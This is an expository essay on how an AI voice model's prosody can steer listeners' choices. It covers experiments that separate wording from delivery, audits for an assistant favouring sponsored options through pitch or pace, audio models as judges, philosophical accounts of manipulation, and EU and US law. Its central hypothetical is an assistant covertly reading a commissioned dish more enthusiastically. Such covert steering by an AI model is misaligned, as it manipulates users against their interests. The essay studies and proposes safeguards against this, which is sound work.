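Participants who overhear a recorded conversation can't ask their own questions. The recorded customer was also reacting to the original delivery, so a laugh that followed a cheerful line may sound strange after a flat one. Re-rendering the customer's lines in a neutral tone would solve this, but the re-rendering can also affect the results. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people judged replies after hearing the earlier dialogue. Their decision thresholds were 12.9 points wider when each speaker had a distinct voice than when one voice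 read everything (p = .015). Every version should therefore use the same arrangement of voices.

Some researchers have tested AI systems with dialogues that keep the user's words fixed and vary the delivery. *Hear2Act* (2026) varies the user's speaking style throughout a task, then checks whether the assistant gathers the right information and makes the right final selection. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, started with 500 conversations about matters such as shopping and travel. They rewrote them so that the assistant failed the user twice, and the user could plausibly start to sound frustrated after either failure. They then made two recordings of the same words, with the frustration starting at different points. They rejected conversations in which they couldn't create a plausible contrast. A choice experiment that selects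 dialogues in this way may not represent ordinary conversations.

### Randomising the voice in live conversations

A live cascaded system is the best setting for measuring the total effect, because the researcher can change the TTS voice and leave the language model alone. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the language model, its instructions and the speech software.
2. Randomly assign each participant to a delivery for the whole conversation.
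3. Save the text of each reply, the audio that actually played and the participant's speech.
4. Compare the choices of everyone assigned to each delivery, including people who hung up early.

Frantzi and colleagues used such a system for spoken debates about feminism, and it could vary the voice instead of the argument. It limited each reply to 125 tokens, or roughly 90 words, and let participants interrupt. The third step matters because a slow voice leaves more time to interrupt, so people may hear less of what the language model wrote.

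*The Sound of Persuasion* describes a phone experiment that used this design to compare male- and female-sounding voices. Random assignment identifies the total effect without any assumptions about how conversations develop, but the system must stay the same throughout the experiment. If the provider updates the model halfway through, or if the assistant learns from earlier users, people within a group no longer all receive the same treatment. Assigning both voices every day at least spreads an update evenly between the groups.

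The live experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the words, but a follow-up can estimate it. The researcher takes transcripts from both groups, re-renders each in both deliveries and plays them to new listeners. If conversations originally held in the lively voice lead to more curry orders even when a flat voice reads them, then the words account for part of the original effect. The result is only an estimate because the new listeners are still overhearing the conversations rather than taking part in them.

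### Taking a speech-to-speech answer apart

With a speech-to-speech model, the researcher has to separate the words from the delivery after the answer is generated. One way is to transcribe the answer, including fillers such as "uh", and have a TTS system speak the transcript in a neutral style with a clone of the original voice. If fewer people follow the advice when they hear the neutral version, the original delivery probably made it more persuasive. But the neutral version may lose meaning that the original conveyed through stress.

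The other way is to keep the delivery and change the words. Software copies the pitch, timing and loudness of the answer onto another text, such as the description of a competing dish. If the delivery raises orders for that dish too, its effect isn't limited to the original wording.

This second operation is much harder. *CopyCat* (2020) distinguishes between a general style or emotion, which software can move from one sentence to another, and rhythm and emphasis, which may not fit a different text. The stress on "half" in "half price today", for example, has no obvious place in "mushroom pasta with salad". Both *CopyCat* and *Do Prosody Transfer Models Transfer Prosody?* (2023) also describe leakage, in which the software copies too much and the new recording sounds like the original speaker. In the 2023 paper, a leading model did best when the text stayed the same, and its speech sounded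 significantly less natural when the text changed.

More recent systems take separate instructions for voice and style, but the two can still interfere with each other. *Location Matters* (2026) kept the text fixed and varied where in a text-to-speech model each instruction took effect. Introducing the style early gave a wider range of styles, while introducing it after the voice reduced unintended changes of style. A researcher who asks for "the same voice, but livelier" therefore needs to measure whether the output matches the request.

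Listeners also need to confirm that the transferred speech has the intended delivery. Torresquintero, Teh and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *ADEPT* that the field had no clear definition of successful prosody transfer. They collected human recordings with prosodic differences that listeners could recognise, and used the listeners' accuracy as a benchmark. If people recognise the same differences much less often in the transferred speech, a null result in a choice experiment may mean only that the transfer failed.

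### Artefacts of re-synthesis

Processing a recording can change more than its delivery. In *Prosody Transfer in Neural Text to Speech* (2019), copying extreme pitch and loudness produced artefacts and made the speech slightly less natural. *Information Sieve* (2021) reports that an older model sometimes repeated or missed words, so the researcher should transcribe every new recording to check the wording.

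Listeners may also distrust speech they think is synthetic. Müller (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people on recordings that were real or came from one of 138 speech systems. Participants recognised 71.2 per cent of the fake recordings, about the same as in 2021, but they also called 35.9 per cent of the real ones fake, up from 27.3 per cent. Accuracy was 61 to 66 per cent for the most convincing kinds of system and 75 to 77 per cent for older kinds, so using different engines for the lively and flat readings would add another difference between them.

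A good control is to re-synthesise every version, including the baseline. The software takes the original answer apart and rebuilds it with its own prosody, so that it goes through the same processing as the neutral version. The figures here are invented:

| Recording | Share ordering the curry |
|---|---|
| Original answer | 62% |
| Rebuilt with its own prosody | 58% |
| Rebuilt with neutral prosody | 53% |

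Comparing the original with the neutral version would overstate the effect of delivery at nine points, because four of those points come from the processing and only five from the change in prosody. The control isn't perfect, since a larger change in prosody may produce more artefacts. Listeners should therefore rate how natural both rebuilt versions sound, and the researcher should replace pairs that differ noticeably in naturalness.

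### Does the system favour some options?

All of these designs test whether a delivery would influence people's choices, which is separate from whether an assistant actually gives some options a better delivery than others. An assistant could read its sponsor's dish in a special way that influences no one, or it could use a lively, highly persuasive reading equally often for every dish.

An auditor needs recordings but no listeners to check for favouritism. The auditor has the assistant present many menus and measures each option's pace, pitch (F0), pauses and loudness. A regression then estimates how each measure differs between options that benefit the provider and those that don't. Ideally, the auditor randomly chooses which dish earns the provider a commission and states this choice in the assistant's instructions. Otherwise, the provider's dishes may sound different just because of their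 names.

The invented example below measures only how much the pitch varies, using the standard deviation of F0 in semitones. The assistant reads out the curry and the pasta four times, once for each combination of reading order and which dish earns the commission.

| Menu order | Commission on | Curry | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry first | Curry | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Curry first | Pasta | 2.6 | 2.8 |
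| Pasta first | Curry | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Pasta first | Pasta | 2.3 | 3.1 |

The regression is

pitch movement = 2.60 + 0.55 × benefit − 0.25 × second − 0.05 × pasta

"Benefit" is 1 for the dish with the commission, "second" is 1 for the second dish, and "pasta" is 1 for the pasta. The assistant moves its pitch by an extra 0.55 semitones for the dish with the commission (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.41 to 0.69). If that dish had always come first, as in the first and last rows, the difference would have been 0.80, because it would have included the 0.25 due to position.

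A real audit would use many menus and account for similarities between readings of the same menu. It would also repeat the regression for pace, pauses and loudness, with a correction for testing several measures. The auditor should also save the text, because the assistant may describe the sponsor's dish in different words, which would alter the delivery. Re-rendering both descriptions in one neutral style would show whether the wording alone favours the sponsor. In a cascade, the speech software usually can't favour the sponsor unless something in the text leads it to, but a speech-to-speech model could do so even with identical words.

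Damann and colleagues call a set of speech measures a "sufficient reduction" if nothing else about the speech affects listeners, and they doubt that pitch, loudness and speed meet this standard. Finding no difference in the four measures therefore doesn't prove that the delivery was neutral. A further check is to train a classifier to identify the sponsored dish from recordings with matching words. If it succeeds on new menus, the assistant's delivery differs in some way for the sponsored dish.

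The auditor can also vary who is asking. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) notes that most bias tests for speech models reuse written material, and so mainly test how models respond to words. It recommends keeping the words the same and changing the speaker's voice. In a shopping audit, this could show whether the assistant promotes the sponsor's dish more warmly to customers who sound elderly.

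To estimate how many orders a bias would affect, the audit needs a result from a listening experiment. Suppose such an experiment found that each extra semitone of pitch movement adds 0.2 to the log-odds of an order. The bias of 0.55 semitones would then add 0.11, which would raise a dish's chance of being ordered from 50 to about 53 per cent.

### Slower speech for a polite request

Speech systems already change their prosody in ways nobody explicitly requested. *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 voices from Google's AI Studio and 11 from OpenAI. Each voice read the same 105-word study introduction 20 times, ten when instructed to sound "polite and formal" and ten when instructed to sound "casual and informal", for a total of 440 recordings. The instructions never mentioned pace.

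All 22 voices were slower on average when asked to be polite, as people tend to be. The difference was significant for all of the Google voices and eight of the OpenAI voices. These averages come from the published figures for each voice:

| | Polite | Casual | Increase in duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google voices | 45.7 seconds | 36.3 seconds | 26% |
| OpenAI voices | 35.5 seconds | 32.9 seconds | 8% |

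The voices varied widely. Google's Charon took 48 per cent longer when polite, while OpenAI's Onyx took less than 3 per cent longer. Rabin and colleagues point out that many of the standardised effects are larger than in a parallel study of people. The durations are easier to interpret, because the standardised effects are relative to the variation between repeated readings by a single voice and can be large when that variation is small.

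The result matters for audits because an instruction about manner can also change the pace. A company that tells its assistant to be more polite about partner products might slow down those descriptions without meaning to. However, the experiment used one script with no competing options, so it isn't evidence that any system favours a product. It also measured only total duration, which doesn't show whether the voices stretched their words or paused more.

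Repeated readings show how much a voice varies even when the text and instruction stay the same. Google's Callirrhoe voice took 48 seconds on average to read the polite version, with a standard deviation of nearly 6 seconds. An auditor who used only one reading of each dish could easily mistake this variation for favouritism.

Deliberate control of delivery was less reliable in some earlier speech models. Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked four of them to say sentences in specified ways in *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*. None could change pace within an utterance on request. The best, GPT-4o-audio, scored 3.65 on a scale where 5 meant following every part of the instruction. These models are now old, and a model that fails to follow an instruction may still change its delivery unintentionally.

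### Can speech models replace human listeners?

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using AI models that accept audio as judges. In the most favourable result, reported by Chiang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four people rated how well 80 recordings followed instructions about style. The average correlation was 0.64 between Gemini and a person, and 0.60 between two people. The comparison favours Gemini because its score combined five separate answers, which reduces random variation. The correlation for GPT-4o was 0.36.

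Agreement was lower for acted dialogues, at 0.32 between Gemini and a person and 0.25 between two people. Gemini was also stricter than people about the dialogues by one model, Step-Audio, finding almost none of them realistic, while people found about a quarter realistic.

*ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) separated the features of speech. Judges heard two recordings and decided which better fitted a description, such as a faster pace or stress on a particular word. They could also call it a tie, except in the questions about pace. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

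| Judgement | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, same words | 91.0 | 88.9 |
| Style, same words | 86.0 | 83.8 |
| Style, different words | 85.3 | 36.6 |
| Emphasis, same words | 87.3 | 43.5 |
| Emphasis, different words | 84.0 | 56.4 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent on pace and 33 per cent on the rest. Gemini was close to human listeners on pace, and on style when the words matched. Differences in wording seem to have misled it about style. It judged emphasis poorly even when the words were identical, which is a serious weakness in a judge for prosody experiments.

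When neither recording stressed the right word, Gemini correctly called a tie only 19.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for people. Some models also favoured a recording because of its position. In the most extreme case, accuracy changed by 29.4 percentage points depending on whether the correct answer came first or second. Researchers who use a model to compare recordings should present every pair in both orders and include pairs with no real difference.

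Miller and colleagues tested whether judges can use a user's tone of voice to choose the more suitable of two replies. Each judge heard one sentence, and only its tone determined which reply was right. Gemini 3 Pro was correct 65.3 per cent of the time when told to pay attention to emotion and prosody, and 55.2 per cent without that hint. People also found the task hard, with a median of 63 per cent. When Gemini received both versions of the sentence and had to match them to the two replies, it scored 91 per cent. A model that does well when comparing two recordings may therefore still be unreliable when judging one.

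The gap was much wider in the longer dialogues, where the right reply depended on when the user had become frustrated. People's median score was 90 per cent, while no model scored above 54.5 per cent, which is close to guessing. The models made similar patterns of errors when the single-sentence test was repeated with human recordings, so synthetic speech doesn't explain their difficulties with that test. Newer models may do better, but they need the same kind of test before they replace human listeners.

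Human judgements aren't a perfect standard either. In *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026), 13 listeners often disagreed about which description fitted a voice better. A panel of AI judges agreed with the majority of listeners on 14 of the 15 items where the panel's scores differed most, but the listeners were also divided on close cases.

For an audit, software can measure pace, F0, pauses and loudness without a judge. Speech models are more useful for screening large numbers of recordings, for example to find readings that clearly miss the intended style before people hear the rest. They can't yet replace participants in a choice experiment, because none of these tests checked whether a model could predict what people would order. A model that has passed a test with one voice may also need to be tested again with the next. In *Same Words,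 Different Judgments*, AI and human ratings agreed better for the study's original voice than for the others.

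## When does an effect of delivery count as manipulation, and what do the rules say?

Every spoken sentence has some pitch and pace, even in a voice its designers call neutral. Suppose 60 per cent of diners order the curry after a lively reading and 50 per cent after a flat one. That ten-point difference can be described as a gain from the lively reading or a loss from the flat one. If shifting choices were enough to make a voice manipulative, both readings would qualify, and the assistant could not speak without manipulating someone. Manipulation must depend on something more, such as how the influence works, whether people can notice it or why the provider chose that delivery.

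Philosophers disagree about which of these matters, and three cases show where their accounts differ. In the first, an assistant stresses the word "peanuts" when it says that a curry contains peanuts. In the second, it reads a sponsored dish in a livelier voice than the rest of the menu. In the third, it uses a warm voice to encourage someone to take a walk every evening.

### Bypassing reason, hiding and not caring

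Cass Sunstein, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. Stressing "peanuts" is clearly not manipulative by this definition, because it draws attention to a fact the diner has reason to consider. The livelier voice for the sponsored dish carries no information about the food, so it looks manipulative if it works through mood or habit. The warm voice is harder to judge, because warmth is no reason to go for a walk but may keep someone listening long enough to hear the reasons. Deciding how much reflection is sufficient takes considerable judgement, since nearly all friendly speech has some effect that nobody reflects on.

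The same recording can also engage one listener's reason and bypass another's, as a confident voice seems to have done with the attentive and distracted listeners that Guyer and colleagues describe. Moti Gorin argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) that people can manipulate others by giving them good reasons, if they choose those reasons only because the reasons will work.

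*Online Manipulation* (Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The target doesn't know about it and could not easily find out, and it typically exploits some weakness in how people decide. Stress on "peanuts" is not hidden, because anyone who hears it understands its purpose. The sponsored dish is the clearest case of manipulation under this definition, particularly if the assistant never mentions the sponsor. The warm voice also looks manipulative if the user takes the warmth for a fixed trait of the assistant when it appears only with health advice. Critics point out that some manipulation is visible. Someone being guilt-tripped often knows what is happening and gives in anyway.

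Michael Klenk makes that objection in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022). He proposes that manipulators want a certain result and don't care whether their method shows the other person any reasons for it. A related, looser criterion is indifference to the other person's interests. The two criteria differ on the warm voice. A health service that sincerely wants its users to live longer is not indifferent to their interests, but it may still be careless in Klenk's sense if it chose the voice only because more people obeyed it. By either criterion, the brighter reading of the sponsored dish's name is manipulative if the provider chose it because it sells, and innocent if the software happened to produce it.

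By all three accounts, the livelier sponsored voice is usually manipulative and the stress on "peanuts" is fine. They disagree about the warm voice, which is a reason to be suspicious of any single score for "manipulativeness".

### Does the choice survive a neutral repetition?

Each account suggests something an experiment could measure. To test whether delivery bypassed people's reason, researchers can let them reconsider. Diners hear the menu with the curry read in either a lively or a flat voice, and make a provisional choice. They then hear both dishes read again in the same neutral voice and make a final choice. If the gap between the groups in the share choosing the curry falls from ten percentage points to three, seven points of the original effect disappeared when people reconsidered.

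A gap that stays at ten points is harder to interpret. The diners may have thought again and still wanted the curry, or they may have stuck to their first answer to be consistent. To separate these explanations, another pair of groups should hear the same recordings but choose only after the second. Repetition could also change minds whatever the tone, because listeners forget spoken prices. A control group that hears the repetition in the original voice would show how much of the change this explains.

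### Why a low rating doesn't prove that the voice was hidden

Researchers usually study awareness by asking people how much the voice influenced them, but a low average is weak evidence that the influence was hidden. Suppose a lively voice changes the orders of ten diners in a hundred, and every diner knows whether it changed theirs. On a scale from 1 to 5, the ten give it a 5 and the other ninety correctly give it a 1. The average is 1.4, close to the 1 that would result if nobody had noticed any influence.

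High ratings of the voice's influence are also weak evidence, because someone who believes that voices matter may blame the voice for a choice they would have made anyway. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people explained their own behaviour with plausible but wrong theories.

People may notice a voice and feel its effect, as many of the Mandarin shoppers did, but not know that the provider chose it to have that effect. On the account of Susser and his co-authors, the influence could then still be hidden.

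A better test is to tell a random half of the diners that the assistant reads sponsored dishes in a livelier voice, and compare the delivery effect in the two halves. If the effect disappears among the diners who were told, it depended on concealment. If it persists, the influence may be harmless, or people may be unable to resist it even when they know about it, so this test alone can't show whether the effect is manipulation.

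### Regret, welfare and purpose

It is easy to ask people whether they regret a choice, but they may not regret one that was worse for them. A diner who got the curry never tasted the pasta, so they may be content with a worse dinner. The experiment with faster "Accept" and "Decline" found no difference in regret, but it also found no clear effect on choices.

Measuring welfare loss requires an estimate of what each option was worth to the person without the special voice. Suppose a diner who has heard both dishes in a neutral reading would pay up to €14 for a €12 pasta and up to €15.50 for a €15 sponsored curry. The pasta leaves them €2 better off and the curry 50 cents, so switching to the curry loses them €1.50. If the voice switches ten such diners in a hundred, the average loss is 15 cents per order. Few people would complain about that amount, but over a million orders it comes to €150,000.

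Welfare can't be the only test of manipulation. If an assistant's warm voice gets someone to walk every evening, that person may be healthier and still object to having been steered.

Evidence of purpose has to come from the provider rather than the listeners, and the most useful documents would be those that record how the company chose the voice. If it compared 27 readings and kept the one that sold most, those documents would show that it chose the voice for sales, even if nobody there meant to mislead anyone. If it instead kept the reading from which customers best remembered the price and the ingredients, the documents would count in its favour.

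### The EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, and has applied since 2 February 2025. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
2. the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
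3. the objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour;
4. this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition is material distortion, which the article defines as appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A delivery effect of ten points shows that some people decided differently, but not that they were less able to make an informed decision. To test that ability, a regulator might check what listeners remember of the price and ingredients after each reading. If people who hear the lively voice buy more curry and know less about it, the case for material distortion is much stronger.

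The requirement of significant harm is the larger obstacle to applying the ban. A slightly worse dinner is not significant harm, so a sponsored menu would almost certainly be allowed. The ban might cover a voice that coaxed people into loans they could not repay. Small losses could also count if they add up, because the recital on manipulation in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* includes harms that accumulate over time.

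Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the ban as applying even without an intention to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" might suggest that a regulator has to prove one. This matters for speech-to-speech models, which could learn during training to use a tone that gets people to agree. Under the recital, however, intention can't be assumed where the distortion comes from factors outside the system that the provider doesn't control.

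The main official guidance on interpreting the ban is the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, adopted two days after the ban began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes. Their examples of subliminal techniques include spoken messages that are too quiet or too well masked by other sounds for people to notice. A lively voice isn't subliminal in that sense because people can hear it, so a case about prosody would probably have to show that the technique was "manipulative" or "deceptive".

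The guidelines also discuss a case close to the warm voice, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban would not cover it, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. The Commission can reach that conclusion through the harm condition alone, so the conclusion doesn't show that the technique respects the smoker's autonomy. On the hidden-influence account, the technique might fail to do so.

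Companies that break Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the same maximum for Article 5's newest ban, on AI-made intimate images without consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

### The Digital Services Act and consumer law

Leschanowsky and colleagues cite the view that legal frameworks largely overlook deceptive patterns in voice applications. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is at least one exception. It forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Its explanatory recital gives the example of making some choices more prominent through "visual, auditory, or other components". An option spoken in a louder or livelier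 voice fits that description well.

Article 25 applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and an assistant that just answers its owner's questions may not be one. It also excludes practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. These exclusions remove most of what researchers have tested. Using a voice to sell meals is a commercial practice, and using one to ask for personal data falls under the GDPR, which requires consent to be informed and freely given. Article 25 still covers choices such as how users want a platform to rank their feed.

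For the sponsored curry, the directive is therefore the more important law today. It forbids practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort the average consumer's economic behaviour, and it does not require significant harm. It defines distortion in nearly the same terms as the AI Act, so a regulator would again have to show that the practice impaired decisions as well as changing them. The undisclosed sponsorship would probably be easier to prosecute than the voice, because hiding a message's commercial intent can itself be a misleading omission.

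### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. Article 10 would prohibit interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface and so would close the gap left by the Digital Services Act. The Commission could investigate some large cross-border infringements itself and fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

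The proposal also contains a blacklist of ten deceptive designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. Of these, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. These concern what a service says or makes people do, and a regulator can recognise them without an experiment. Prosody would more likely fall under the general prohibition, where the regulator has to argue each case. The Commission could later add patterns to the list, a power that Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. With an entry such as "reading a paid option more prominently than the others without saying so", regulators would not have to measure a delivery effect.

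The proposal also treats the decision to keep using a service as a commercial decision, so a voice that keeps people talking could be unfair even if it isn't used to sell anything. Article 17 could matter for voices too, because it covers features that encourage compulsive use, including some interactions with AI. The main remedy is to let users turn these features off. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves against designs that companies test and profit from. The Commission considered switching such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly out of concern for business models.

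The proposal would recognise consumers as vulnerable because of disability, age, credulity or a circumstance grave enough to impair their judgement. Sibony and colleagues see progress in recognising that personal circumstances can cause vulnerability. Domínguez de Olazábal stresses that exhaustion or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure. In a prosody case, the proposal's wording affects whose reactions are relevant, because an experiment on healthy 22-year-olds would provide little evidence of how a soothing voice affects someone recently bereaved.

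None of this is law yet. Parliament and the member states still have to take positions, and the rules would apply twelve months after entering into force. In *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* ("Five reasons why the Digital Fairness Act is a wimpy law"), Meineck (2026) counts Article 10 among the ambitious parts of a generally soft proposal, but thinks its value will depend on enforcement.

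### The United States

The United States has no federal statute on manipulative AI voices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A lively reading of a true description makes no false claim, so deception would be hard to prove unless the voice implied one, for example by sounding like a customer who had enjoyed the meal. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses to a large number of people can count as substantial injury.

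American rules are more specific about disclosures. Under the FTC's endorsement guides, a spoken disclosure should have a "volume, speed, and cadence" that ordinary consumers can easily hear and understand, and the agency uses similar wording in its orders against companies. This is effectively a rule about prosody. It would apply if an assistant rushed or muttered a price condition, much like the quiet cancelling instructions in the survey by Owens and colleagues, but not if it read a sponsored option unusually well.

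For online subscriptions, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act also requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to cancel. The FTC used it against Amazon over Prime's enrolment and cancellation screens, and Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion. California's privacy law goes further in one respect, because it covers an interface's effects. Agreement does not count as consent if a company obtains it through an interface that has the substantial effect of impairing a user's choice.

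### What a regulator would have to prove

The table sets out what each rule requires in addition to evidence that the voice changed choices.

| Rule | Applies to | What else a regulator must show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | AI systems in the EU | A manipulative, deceptive or subliminal technique, impaired decisions and significant harm |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Traders in the EU | Impaired decisions and a lack of professional diligence, or a misleading or aggressive practice |
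| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms, where consumer and data protection law don't apply | Deception, manipulation or impaired decisions |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Traders with an online interface | Likely deception, manipulation or material distortion |
| FTC Act, Section 5 (unfairness) | Most US businesses | Substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh |

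The case file would start with recordings of what customers heard. It would also need an audit comparing how the assistant delivers each option, and a listening experiment in which the delivery varies but the words stay the same. Internal documents would help in assessing professional diligence and the system's objective under the AI Act.

No published case in the EU or the United States appears to have been decided on the prosody of an AI voice. Enforcement of the AI Act is new. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) dates the first test of the rules to October 2026, and that test did not involve selling by voice. A month earlier, Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first checks on banned AI practices. The checks covered telemarketing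 among other sectors, but they may not have examined how an AI speaks to customers, since the Act also bans most systems that read employees' emotions and a call centre could be checked for those instead.

### Equal delivery for every option

The most direct safeguard is to require an assistant to read all the options in the same way. The readings cannot be identical, because the words differ and English speakers normally let their pitch fall on the last item of a list, so a workable rule would set a tolerance for each feature of delivery. Regulating pitch alone would not be enough, since Leschanowsky and colleagues cite research in which English speakers marked prominent syllables mainly through loudness and duration.

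A rule requiring equal delivery would deprive listeners of useful emphasis, such as stress on "peanuts" in an allergy warning, so it needs an exception for warnings and prices. It also doesn't address the choice between buying and not buying. If an excited voice makes people spend more, reading every product with the same excitement follows the rule and is still profitable. A less strict rule would have the assistant pick at random which option gets the livelier reading. Across many customers, no seller would have an advantage, though each customer would still hear one option read in a livelier voice than the rest.

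### User control

Users could also choose the voice, its speed and how expressive it is. Leschanowsky and colleagues found that few interfaces offer direct control of speaking rate. Siri is an exception, with a speed slider in its accessibility settings. Such control is useful apart from any concern about manipulation, particularly for blind people, many of whom prefer much faster speech and can't read a screen instead.

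Letting users adjust the voice is weaker as protection, because most people leave settings alone and the voice a person likes best could be the one that persuades them most. Domínguez de Olazábal's comparison with cookie banners also applies, since companies can make the controls tiresome and then cite the annoyance as an argument against the rules. A single switch for a plain voice in purchases and consent requests would be less of a burden than a page of sliders.

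### A neutral repetition before paying or agreeing

Before a purchase or consent becomes final, the assistant could repeat the main facts in a neutral tone, including the price and the alternative. This would apply the experiment described earlier as a safeguard. Hearing the facts again also gives listeners a second chance to remember the numbers, which may help more than the neutral tone does.

Repeating two short meal descriptions in a neutral way takes about six seconds, which is acceptable when someone is ordering dinner but far too long for a song request. Repeating an 18-second permission request would bring it to 36 seconds. People who hear a repetition before every small decision will stop listening to it, so it makes most sense for decisions about large sums, subscriptions and sensitive data. "Neutral" would also need a definition, since otherwise a company could make the repetition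 so dull that nobody took in the alternative. No experiment has yet tested whether such a repetition undoes a delivery effect.

### Logs of prosody settings

A log would let an auditor find out later how an assistant spoke. In a cascaded system, it could hold the text, voice name, style instructions, speed and software version. The provider would still have to keep the audio, or at least measurements of it, because the same voice with the same instructions can produce noticeably different readings, and a speech-to-speech model may have no separate settings to store.

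Storing the replies is cheap, since a minute of speech compressed at 24 kilobits per second takes about 180 kilobytes, and a million one-minute replies fit into 180 gigabytes. Privacy is the larger problem. Even if the provider deletes the user's side of the conversation, a reply about the side effects of an antidepressant reveals a good deal about who was asking. Keeping a random sample for a few months would limit this and would still be enough for an audit across many customers, though not for one person's complaint. The AI Act's requirement to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable format doesn't replace the stored audio, because the mark identifies speech as synthetic but doesn't record why one dish sounded better than another.
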